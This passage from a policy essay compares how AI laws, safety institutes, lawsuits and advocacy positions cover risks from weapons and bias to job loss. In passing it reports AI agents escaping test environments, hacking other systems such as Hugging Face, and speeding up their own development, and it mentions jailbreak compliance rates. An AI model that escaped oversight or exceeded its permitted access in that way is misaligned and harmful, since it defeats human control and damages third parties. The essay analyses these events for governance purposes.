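This argument is weaker for harms that come from training. Neither employers nor users can fix a chatbot that flatters its users. The code includes public mental health among its examples, so the developer of the hypothetical chatbot linked to 60 suicides would have to consider the danger, which is more than SB 53 requires. But the developer would also decide whether the danger was systemic, and it would have an obvious reason to conclude that it wasn't.

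### The rules on uses will arrive last

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the law firm Cooley says came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the rules for stand-alone systems, including hiring and credit software, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

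The rules on advanced models kept their timetable. ComplexDiscovery reported in June that the AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, would still get its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026. Europe's law began with hiring tools, but the EU can now enforce its rules on bioweapons and loss of control more than a year before its rules on hiring tools. The applicants in Lyon can still rely on older discrimination and data protection laws. But they usually have to suspect discrimination before they can use those laws, and a rejected applicant rarely sees how the software treated everyone else.

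Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that supporters of the delay wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the duties began. That is a fair reason, because a small software firm can't easily show that its data are good enough without a standard that defines "good enough". The model code took nine months to draft, but it was written for a handful of very rich companies, while standards for high-risk uses have to work for banks, schools, hospitals and police forces.

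The amendments also strengthened some protections. They ban AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says these bans take effect on 2 December 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also give companies wider legal grounds for processing personal data to detect bias. For example, a developer needs to know which applicants are disabled to check whether a tool rejects too many of them.

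The first big test of the model rules may come soon. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Act has a serious gap, because a model can escape before anyone has sold it.

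### Britain drops bias from its institute's remit

When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted it to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the institute would study serious risks with security implications and would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His department would deal with those issues through other programmes, including a competition for ways to reduce bias.

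A security remit can cover lesser harms as well as catastrophic ones. Kyle's letter includes fraud and child sexual abuse alongside biological weapons, and announces a new team on criminal misuse. Most frauds are lesser harms, but they fall within the remit because a criminal commits them. A bank whose software unfairly refuses loans may hurt just as many people, but it falls outside the remit because it hasn't broken into anything or intended any harm.

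Critics objected for different reasons. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned" in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. AI Now, an American research institute, was more worried about the new partnership with defence scientists. It argued that advanced models have security weaknesses, so using them in defence work could endanger national security.

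The government's defence was that little had changed. Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security "from the start", as Fortune (2025) reported. Hogarth's claim doesn't fit Sunak's description very well, but it fits the institute's output better. AISI lists its articles back to February 2024, and no title mentions bias, before or after the change of name. Many of the articles are about hacking, chemistry and biology, or AI systems that evade control, and many others cover testing methods, partnerships and grants. Titles are only a rough guide, since a general article on testing methods could include work on bias.

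AISI has also published more on present harms than its new name suggests. Its *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, covers six areas of risk. One is AI's influence on people, and another is society's resilience to problems such as overreliance on AI and job market disruption. AISI researchers have since studied sycophancy, political persuasion and the effect of AI on office work.

AISI surveyed 2,028 people in Britain for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and found that 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Of all respondents, 4% did so daily. The researchers also looked at a forum for users of an AI companion service. When the service went down, posts rose to more than 30 times the average, and many users described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. An agency limited to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would have had no reason to do this work.

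The institute studies effects closely tied to what models can do, and its trends report leaves out "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". Testing a model can show whether it is persuasive or good at hacking, but not whether employers have stopped hiring graduates.

### America's centre and its missing reports

A few months later, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the Department of Commerce told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess AI from rival countries, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The last task can conflict with the others, because an agency that finds a serious danger in an American model gives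 foreign governments a reason to regulate it.

The word "demonstrable" also matters, because testers can show that a model finds security flaws but can't demonstrate gradual disempowerment in a laboratory. A loss of control may also be hard to demonstrate until it happens.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek shows how a security framing can bring some social harms back into scope. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Misinformation counted as a security problem here because it favoured a foreign government. A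 model that misled voters on behalf of an American party would do similar damage, but would fit much less easily within CAISI's remit.

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let the research appear (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Ro Khanna, a Democrat, objected that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026).

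By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it had no permanent leader, had a budget of $10 million a year (about an eighth of its British counterpart's) and had been told to report informally to a White House office. The story slightly overstates when it says that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In July the centre and AISI released a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. In October the company Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks made through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On 24 November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best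 Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra help AI gives someone beyond the tools they already had, and "SI" is the president's preferred term for AI.

The American centre still publishes its methods, but the public sees much less of what it finds when it tests particular models. Some secrecy is sensible, but AISI is less secretive, withholding its most dangerous test methods while publishing the overall results. Dropping bias from an agency's remit doesn't guarantee better work on weapons, and without overall results outsiders can't tell whether the American centre is doing its narrower job well.

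### Suing over chatbots

American officials have also turned to laws that existed long before chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states did so on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), they claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people who were considering suicide or violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. No court has yet decided whether the states are right.

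The FTC confirmed the same month that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

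The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people".

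Consumer law can count separate harms together, which is almost the opposite of SB 53's single-incident rule. Sixty separate deaths linked to one chatbot would count together, and so would a $5 overcharge to ten million customers, which comes to $50 million. Consumer law is therefore well suited to lesser harms that add up, if customers suffered them or claims misled people. It suits a biased hiring tool less well, since the applicant didn't buy the software, and discrimination law is usually a more direct route.

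It is also poorly suited to disasters that haven't happened. Suppose two companies release models with equally weak safeguards against helping to make biological weapons. One advertises its model as safe, while the other warns that the safeguards might fail. Before any attack, the FTC would have a much better deception case against the first company, although the models are equally dangerous. It could accuse both of unfairness, but it would have to persuade a court that injury was likely, which is hard if the chance of an attack is one in a thousand.

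Laws on catastrophic risk can help here, because a company that publishes a safety plan under SB 53 and then ignores it may have deceived the public. Subpoenas can also uncover evidence that an auditor with a narrow brief would never report.

Enforcement depends a lot on who runs the FTC. The agency is investigating AI companies, but in July it also proposed to treat some state AI laws as preempted, and a future chair could drop the investigation. State attorneys general can sue without the FTC's permission, which makes them a useful backstop. But lawsuits often take years, and the company may have replaced the model several times by the time a court rules.

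### What each starting point catches

Each approach covers risks that the others miss, so together they deal with weapons, biased hiring and unsafe chatbots quite well, at least where all of them are in force. But none would do much about a loss of two million office jobs over five years.

| Starting point | Can catch before harm | Catches only after the event | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (SB 53) | Poor planning for weapons, autonomous attacks and loss of control | A loss of control that injures someone | Biased hiring, separate chatbot deaths, job loss |
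| Uses (EU high-risk rules, from December 2027) | Biased software for hiring, lending and policing | New abuses, once legislators add them to the list | Help with pathogens, military AI, most job loss |
| Individual rights (discrimination and data protection law) | Some unlawful uses of personal data | A biased rejection, if the applicant can prove it | Harms that violate nobody's rights, such as jobs that employers never create |
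| Systemic risk from models (EU code) | The four main risks, and others that the developer judges systemic | Serious incidents, through reports to regulators | Risks that the developer wrongly rules out, and most harm from small models |
| National security (UK and US institutes) | Dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry | Dangers in models that testers first see after release | Unfair decisions by lawful businesses |
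| Consumer and child protection (state lawsuits and the FTC) | Misleading claims about safety | Deaths, delusions and other injuries to users | Rare disasters with no victims yet, especially where the company gave an honest warning |

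## Which risks does each position on AI development leave out?

Disagreements about AI law often stem from whether people think companies should build more powerful AI quickly, slowly or not at all. People on each side tend to raise different dangers. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described factions that mostly promoted their own views without acknowledging the alternatives. One way to find out whether that is still true is to check each side's texts against the same list of risks.

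### The checklist

- Misuse: people use AI for crimes or attacks, including attacks with biological weapons.
- Loss of control: people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down.
- Concentration of power: a few companies, officials or states gain too much power over everyone else.
- War and racing between states: governments fight over AI, or cut corners to get ahead.
- Work and inequality: people lose jobs or income, and the gains go to a few.
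- Discrimination and rights: AI systems treat groups unfairly or violate people's privacy and freedom.
- Damage to shared knowledge: false or synthetic content leaves people unable to agree on facts.
- Environmental harm: data centres use large amounts of electricity and water.
- Welfare of AI systems: some systems might be able to suffer.
- Forgone benefits: slower progress delays cures and other gains. AI doesn't cause this harm, but some people count it as a risk of caution.

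Writers can leave a risk out for good reasons. They may have explained why they discount it, or they may be leaving it to other people. If they do neither, they may have overlooked it. But a short essay can't cover everything, so an omission alone is weak evidence of neglect.

### Halting development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied superintelligence for more than two decades, wants governments to stop AI from becoming much more capable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which SB 53 covers a model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips,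 which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues list many dangers, including mass unemployment, wars that start because AI undermines nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks, new biological weapons, and governments that use surveillance and propaganda to hold on to power. They think humanity could probably survive all of these. They put loss of control first because they think it would plausibly lead to extinction.

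Supporters of a halt also have recent evidence about loss of control. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), written a year after the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien recount how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July.

Scher and colleagues don't discuss discrimination, environmental harm or the welfare of AI systems. They would probably reply that a plan to prevent extinction doesn't need to cover these problems, which is fair as far as the training limit goes. But they also recommend a halt as a way to reduce unemployment and misuse, so it is reasonable to ask which other problems it would leave unsolved. People could keep using existing AI under the agreement, so biased hiring tools would still reject applicants unfairly, and data centres would still use electricity to run them.

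Supporters of a halt are more open about its drawbacks. They accept that it would give up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, end America's technological lead and create some openings for authoritarian rule. Those openings are hard to avoid because a limit on computing power doesn't work for long by itself. Better algorithms have historically cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years (3⁴·² ≈ 100), and anyone could then train it without approval.

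Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some AI research too, and have governments check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it. They argue that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close and someone can control it. It is less persuasive to anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off, since governments would gain the power to track researchers immediately.

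In *Stop!*, Geoff Ralston (2026), a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, gives the usual answer to concerns about forgone benefits. He argues that specialised systems, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can save lives without general superintelligence. This works for diseases where researchers already know which narrow problem to solve, but nobody knows how many diseases that is.

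### Building with safeguards

Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases in five to ten years. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he argues that companies must slow down. One reason is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other is his fear that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

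At the start of the essay, he lists the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and he thinks commercial competition makes them all worse. He also fears that authoritarian states will build AI if democracies don't. His longer essay from January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), discusses people using AI to seize power and warns against treating AI risk in a "quasi-religious way".

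Amodei proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, having democracies agree among themselves to limit the pace of AI, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, have them tested and audited, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two principles would slow companies down by stopping AI from taking over its own development completely and by pacing the most advanced AI in general. Amodei rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable".

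All five principles concern how companies build and test models. None is about jobs, although Amodei had named economic disruption as a serious risk two months earlier. He seems to have left that subject to Anthropic's separate work on economic scenarios, which the September essay links to. But someone who read only the proposals for legislation would not learn what Congress should do about unemployment. Discrimination and environmental harm are missing from both lists, and Amodei doesn't name anyone else who should deal with them.

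Critics have focused on power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but asks whether AI companies should police themselves, especially when Anthropic is winning the race. Amodei has partly answered this by asking for legislation. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports Amodei's warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

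The answer is incomplete because pacing can itself concentrate power. Amodei says that some of the most useful coordination between companies faces legal obstacles and would need government support. If four companies agree to improve their models more slowly, they may reduce the risk of an accident, but they may also shield themselves from competition with one another and with newcomers, which competition law exists to prevent. An evaluator inside one company could check its safety tests, but its role would not include judging whether the agreement had weakened competition across the industry.

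### What company frameworks track

AI companies' safety frameworks describe which dangerous abilities the companies test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of ability: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, kept cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, and added AI that improves itself.

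Under the rule OpenAI gave for its new list, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The sudden release of a pathogen easily meets the rule, but a chatbot that slowly shifts the opinions of millions of voters probably doesn't, because the damage is gradual and a later government might repair it. The rule therefore excludes most of what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk. OpenAI gives a reason for this exclusion, whereas Amodei gives none for the gaps in his lists.

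OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. This divides the work within one company. The drawback is that an investigation starts after people have the model, whereas a threshold in the framework can hold back a release.

Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind made the opposite choice and added harmful manipulation to its framework, meaning AI that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The framework already covered weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research, and the same update expanded its coverage of models that might resist shutdown. The two leading companies had much the same evidence, so neither decision followed from the science alone.

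The difference may matter less in Europe. Both OpenAI and Google have signed the EU's code of practice, so they must assess harmful manipulation there anyway. OpenAI's users elsewhere depend more on what the company decides.

OpenAI's list may also change again. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An incident as large as the Hugging Face breach will naturally shift the focus of a rewrite towards hacking, and there has been no comparable incident involving persuasion.

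OpenAI's requests to Congress have a similar emphasis. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published its proposal for a federal law on 2 June 2026. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* points to the government's expertise in cybersecurity and in defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Federal agencies also know a good deal about employment discrimination, but OpenAI has less reason to mention this when proposing a law on the most advanced models.

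### Building faster

Accelerationists think the greater danger is moving too slowly. In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed the fear that AI will decide to kill people, arguing that software isn't alive and doesn't want anything. He called the fear of permanent unemployment a fallacy. On inequality, he argued that the owners of a technology get rich by selling it to as many people as possible. He accepted that criminals will misuse AI, but thought that existing laws and defensive AI could deal with them. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* the same year, he argued that advanced societies look after the environment better than stagnant ones.

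The most prominent recent statement came from JD Vance, the American vice president, at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that AI would make workers more productive and would not replace them. He also wanted AI to be free of "ideological bias", by which he meant political slant in chatbots. That is different from discrimination, such as a hiring tool that marks down women.

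Accelerationists have mostly considered job loss and extinction and given reasons for dismissing them, but those reasons can still be wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't alive either, and the harm to the company didn't depend on whether they "wanted" anything. History supports Andreessen's point about jobs, since workers have found new ones after earlier waves of automation, but his argument would fail if AI could do the new jobs too.

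Discrimination is the clearer gap, since Andreessen wrote at length about attempts to censor AI and much less about people whom AI treats unfairly. He would probably reply, as he does about crime, that discrimination is already illegal. But as in Europe, rejected applicants rarely learn enough to use that law.

### Building before China

A related position treats rivalry with China as the main reason for speed. The White House set it out in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes technological dominance as a "national security imperative". The plan also covers safety. Its summary in the AGORA database of AI policies, *2025 AI Action Plan*, mentions biosecurity, evaluations, interpretability research, retraining for workers and safeguards against deepfakes.

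Other omissions are deliberate. The White House told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. Its stated reason was that government should deal only with AI free of ideological bias. This doesn't show that biased software is harmless or that data centres don't raise emissions.

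The plan also treats the race as something to win and pays little attention to the danger of racing. If American officials cut a safety test from six weeks to two because a Chinese model is close behind, Chinese officials have a reason to do the same. The plan's supporters would reply that whoever leads gets to set the rules, and that a country in second place can't make anyone safe. Scher and colleagues, who favor a halt, accept part of this. They think that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They propose verifying that both countries have stopped, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone could trust the inspections.

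In May 2026 the administration signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from its earlier approach. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers that the government might have access to a model for up to 30 days. According to Amodei's November essay, the White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. These additions deal with misuse, loss of control and the danger of racing, but not with the subjects that the White House deleted in 2025.

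### Putting rights first

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated systems, explained in 2025 why it doesn't organise its work around superintelligence. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, but they criticise longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. They also criticise the quantitative style of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good using evidence and calculation.

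They first object that treating superintelligence as inevitable turns a guess about the future into a fixed assumption of policy. They also think calculations about extinction use numbers more precise than anyone can justify. If someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people, the result outweighs any present harm. Finally, they object that these calculations seem neutral but leave out values that are hard to quantify, such as dignity and justice.

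The objection to infinite numbers is a good one, but it doesn't apply to everyone on the other side. Scher and colleagues argue from a 10% chance of extinction, which amounts to 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today, without counting anybody in the future. The complaint about false precision does apply to them, because the 10% comes from experts' opinions. The charge that they treat superintelligence as inevitable applies least, since they wrote a treaty to prevent it.

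Müller and Spielkamp list AlgorithmWatch's work on discrimination, election misinformation, the conditions of workers who train AI, and the effects of data centres on nearby communities. They criticise the longtermist philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for writing about the grand challenges of AI without mentioning environmental damage. But Müller and Spielkamp's own paper has similar gaps. It mentions new weapons and "digital beings" only in a footnote listing MacAskill and Moorhouse's worries, and it doesn't raise cyberattacks or war between states as concerns.

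AlgorithmWatch could fairly call this a division of labour, since it has no biologists to test whether a model can help make a virus and other organisations do. But the group's argument about money makes that reply harder to accept. Müller and Spielkamp complain that long-term safety research gets "outsized resources", citing $336 million from Open Philanthropy alone. If that money moved to rights groups, someone else would have to fund the work on weapons and control.

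Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", goes further and denies in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "AI" refers to a coherent set of technologies. The label covers chess programs, translation, face matching and systems that predict the shapes of proteins, and she thinks lumping them together is part of the sales pitch. If she is right, "AI will escape our control" is a confused sentence, and leaving it off a list of risks is a reasoned rejection. The objection works against vague claims but not against a claim about particular software, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because people can describe what those agents did without using the word "AI".

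Bender treats her stance as a matter of principle, but some critics consider it careless. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and treats it as something to "hate, to mock, and to ignore". That charge fits some commentators, but not Müller and Spielkamp, who read the texts they disagree with and answer them at length.

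### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both the hopes and the fears about superintelligence. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. A laboratory can invent a new method in a year, but companies then have to turn it into products, and hospitals, courts and factories have to reorganise before they get much out of it.

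Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI-driven change to be slow enough for people to adapt. They discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, but expect people and organisations to stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If they are right, they think inequality, job losses, discrimination, concentrated power and a polluted information environment matter more than catastrophe. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make these problems worse. For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents.

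They explicitly reject the scenario of a rapid loss of control. They see no need to imagine a world much further ahead, because they have already rejected the idea of a sudden leap in AI's abilities. That is consistent, but it leaves the reader without a plan if the leap happens. They could reply that they also want governments to reduce uncertainty, which would give some warning.

Narayanan and Kapoor also announced, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that they would write less about AI's present effects, the subject of their earlier project *AI Snake Oil*, and more about the medium term. Someone who read only their newer essays might conclude that they had never cared about faulty prediction software, which they had spent years criticising.

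### The missing quadrant

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan started a research organisation, STABL, with the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use a chart in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to explain the gap they want to fill. One axis is whether someone takes AI's power to transform society seriously. The other is whether they take seriously the bottlenecks, such as laws, habits and professional rules, that slow its effects.

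Many AI executives accept AI's power but ignore the bottlenecks, and Kapoor and colleagues say some of the industry's strongest critics do too. The opposite group understands the bottlenecks but treats existing institutions as fixed, and may end up resisting self-driving cars even though they are safer than human drivers. STABL aims to take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously. In medicine, for example, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly everything, while others answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would accept that trials take years and ask how to make them faster.

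This fills a gap, especially on forgone benefits. If a new drug waits eight years for approval, better trials might get it to patients sooner, but neither faster AI development nor a halt would. It also moves the school some way from its 2025 position, because STABL plans to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In STABL's first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced. Amodei says AI is already helping to build its successors. Both can be true, because an AI system may speed up much of a laboratory's work without being able to run an open-ended project by itself.

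The chart leaves out what people value. It sorts them by what they expect AI to do, so a civil rights lawyer worried about surveillance and a taxi company worried about its profits might appear in the same place. It also puts people who want a halt beside the executives they want to stop. This grouping is unfair to Scher and colleagues, who considered resilience and gave reasons for doubting it. They think some weapons are much cheaper to use than to defend against, and that attackers may have powerful AI before anyone has secured the systems they attack. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central, but in their four theses they don't say what to do about a weapon that society can't withstand.

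The theses also do not name any particular harm. The outline of STABL's research plan mentions labour markets and "specific benefits and harms", which may or may not include discrimination, pollution or the welfare of AI systems. Kapoor and colleagues might reply that they were announcing an organisation and did not need to list every danger. They also say they want to work with groups elsewhere on the chart, and could divide the work with them if those groups agree.

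### The positions compared

The table compares the texts, and individual supporters may well care about risks that these texts don't mention. "Stressed" means that a risk is central to the argument, and "mentioned" means that the writers raise it as a concern of their own. "Rejected" means that they discount it for a stated reason or deliberately remove it. "Race" means that they see falling behind as the main danger.

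The halt column comes from Scher and colleagues, and the rights-group column comes from Müller and Spielkamp. The company column combines the risks and principles that Amodei lists, his January essay, and the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The accelerationist column uses Andreessen's two texts and Vance's speech, and the China column uses the 2025 Action Plan. The last column draws on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay and the announcement of STABL.

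| Risk | Halt | Companies | Accelerationists | Rivalry with China | Rights groups | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Mentioned | Stressed | Mentioned | Stressed | Absent | Mentioned |
| Loss of control | Stressed | Stressed | Rejected | Mentioned | Rejected as a priority | Rejected |
| Concentration of power | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Stressed | Mentioned |
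| War and racing | Mentioned | Mentioned | Race | Race | Absent | Mentioned |
| Work and inequality | Mentioned | Mentioned | Rejected | Mentioned | Mentioned | Stressed |
| Discrimination and rights | Absent | Absent | Free speech only | Rejected, except free speech | Stressed | Mentioned |
| Shared knowledge | Mentioned | Companies differ | Rejected | Deepfakes only | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Environmental harm | Absent | Absent | Rejected | Rejected | Stressed | Absent |
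| Welfare of AI systems | Absent | Absent | Rejected | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Forgone benefits | Mentioned | Stressed | Stressed | Stressed | Mentioned | Stressed |

People on every side know about loss of control but disagree about how likely it is and how much attention it deserves, so adding it to more lists of risks would change very little.

Concentration of power appears in every column, but people mean different things by it. Andreessen worries about large companies using regulation to shut out start-ups, Müller and Spielkamp worry about the companies themselves, and Amodei worries about authoritarian states. A proposal to license AI developers would alarm Andreessen and might please Müller and Spielkamp, but Amodei would still want to know how it dealt with China. An official who heard all of them call for "less concentration of power" could easily think they agreed.

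Of the risks left out, environmental harm is the most likely to have been overlooked, at least by those who want a halt and by the companies. Neither gives a reason for omitting it or says who should deal with it. The omission also affects their advice. If Scher and colleagues took electricity use seriously, they might propose limits on running existing models as well as on training new ones. Companies could cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whom Müller and Spielkamp quote as saying that AI's benefits for the climate will far outweigh its energy use. He may be right, but the prospect of future benefits doesn't help towns whose water data centres are using now.

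Whether to include the welfare of AI systems is harder to judge. Andreessen's view that software isn't alive would rule it out as a concern, and most of the others don't raise it. Amodei's lists leave it out partly because Anthropic began separate research on it in 2025. The others may be right to omit it if they think AI suffering is very unlikely, but they would need to say so for readers to know.

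### A longer list and its price

Some campaigners have tried to cover most of the checklist in one document. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute promoted in March, calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. It also opposes monopolies and calls for the gains from AI to be shared widely and for companies to be required to test chatbots for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

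The declaration's signatories oppose legal personhood for AI and add that nobody should design AI systems that deserve it. They thereby concede that a system could deserve personhood, but they would avoid the moral problem of its welfare by not building such systems.

The declaration omits environmental harm and doesn't directly mention discrimination or people using AI to make weapons. The coalition's breadth probably explains the first two omissions, since Bannon and Rice would struggle to agree on either issue. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, added its own statement to the declaration, warning of "discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes" and asking for stronger labour rights, copyright protection and civil rights.

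## When is a narrow focus justified?

A government that recognizes a longer list of risks still has to decide which one to spend money on first. Anyone who calls a narrow focus a distortion needs some idea of what an undistorted focus would be, and critics seldom say what theirs is. Possible benchmarks include expected harm, how much good the next unit of effort would do, and fairness to the people AI is already harming. The same budget can look sensible by one benchmark and badly distorted by another.

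### Expected harm

Suppose one AI harm kills 1,000 people every year, and another has a 0.1% chance each year of killing 10 million. The second has an expected toll of 0.001 × 10,000,000, or 10,000 deaths a year. Judged by expected deaths, an agency would be right to give most of its attention to the second harm, even though that harm would kill nobody in almost every year.

If the true chance is 0.01%, the expected toll falls to 1,000 deaths and the two harms are equal. At 0.001%, the ordinary harm is ten times worse. The ranking therefore depends on whether the annual chance is above or below one in 10,000, which nobody can measure well. Waiting for more evidence hardly helps, because ten years without a catastrophe would be 99.0% likely if the annual chance were 0.1% and 99.9% likely if it were 0.01%. The experts and forecasters described earlier gave estimates that differed by much more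 than a factor of ten, though partly because they defined catastrophe differently.

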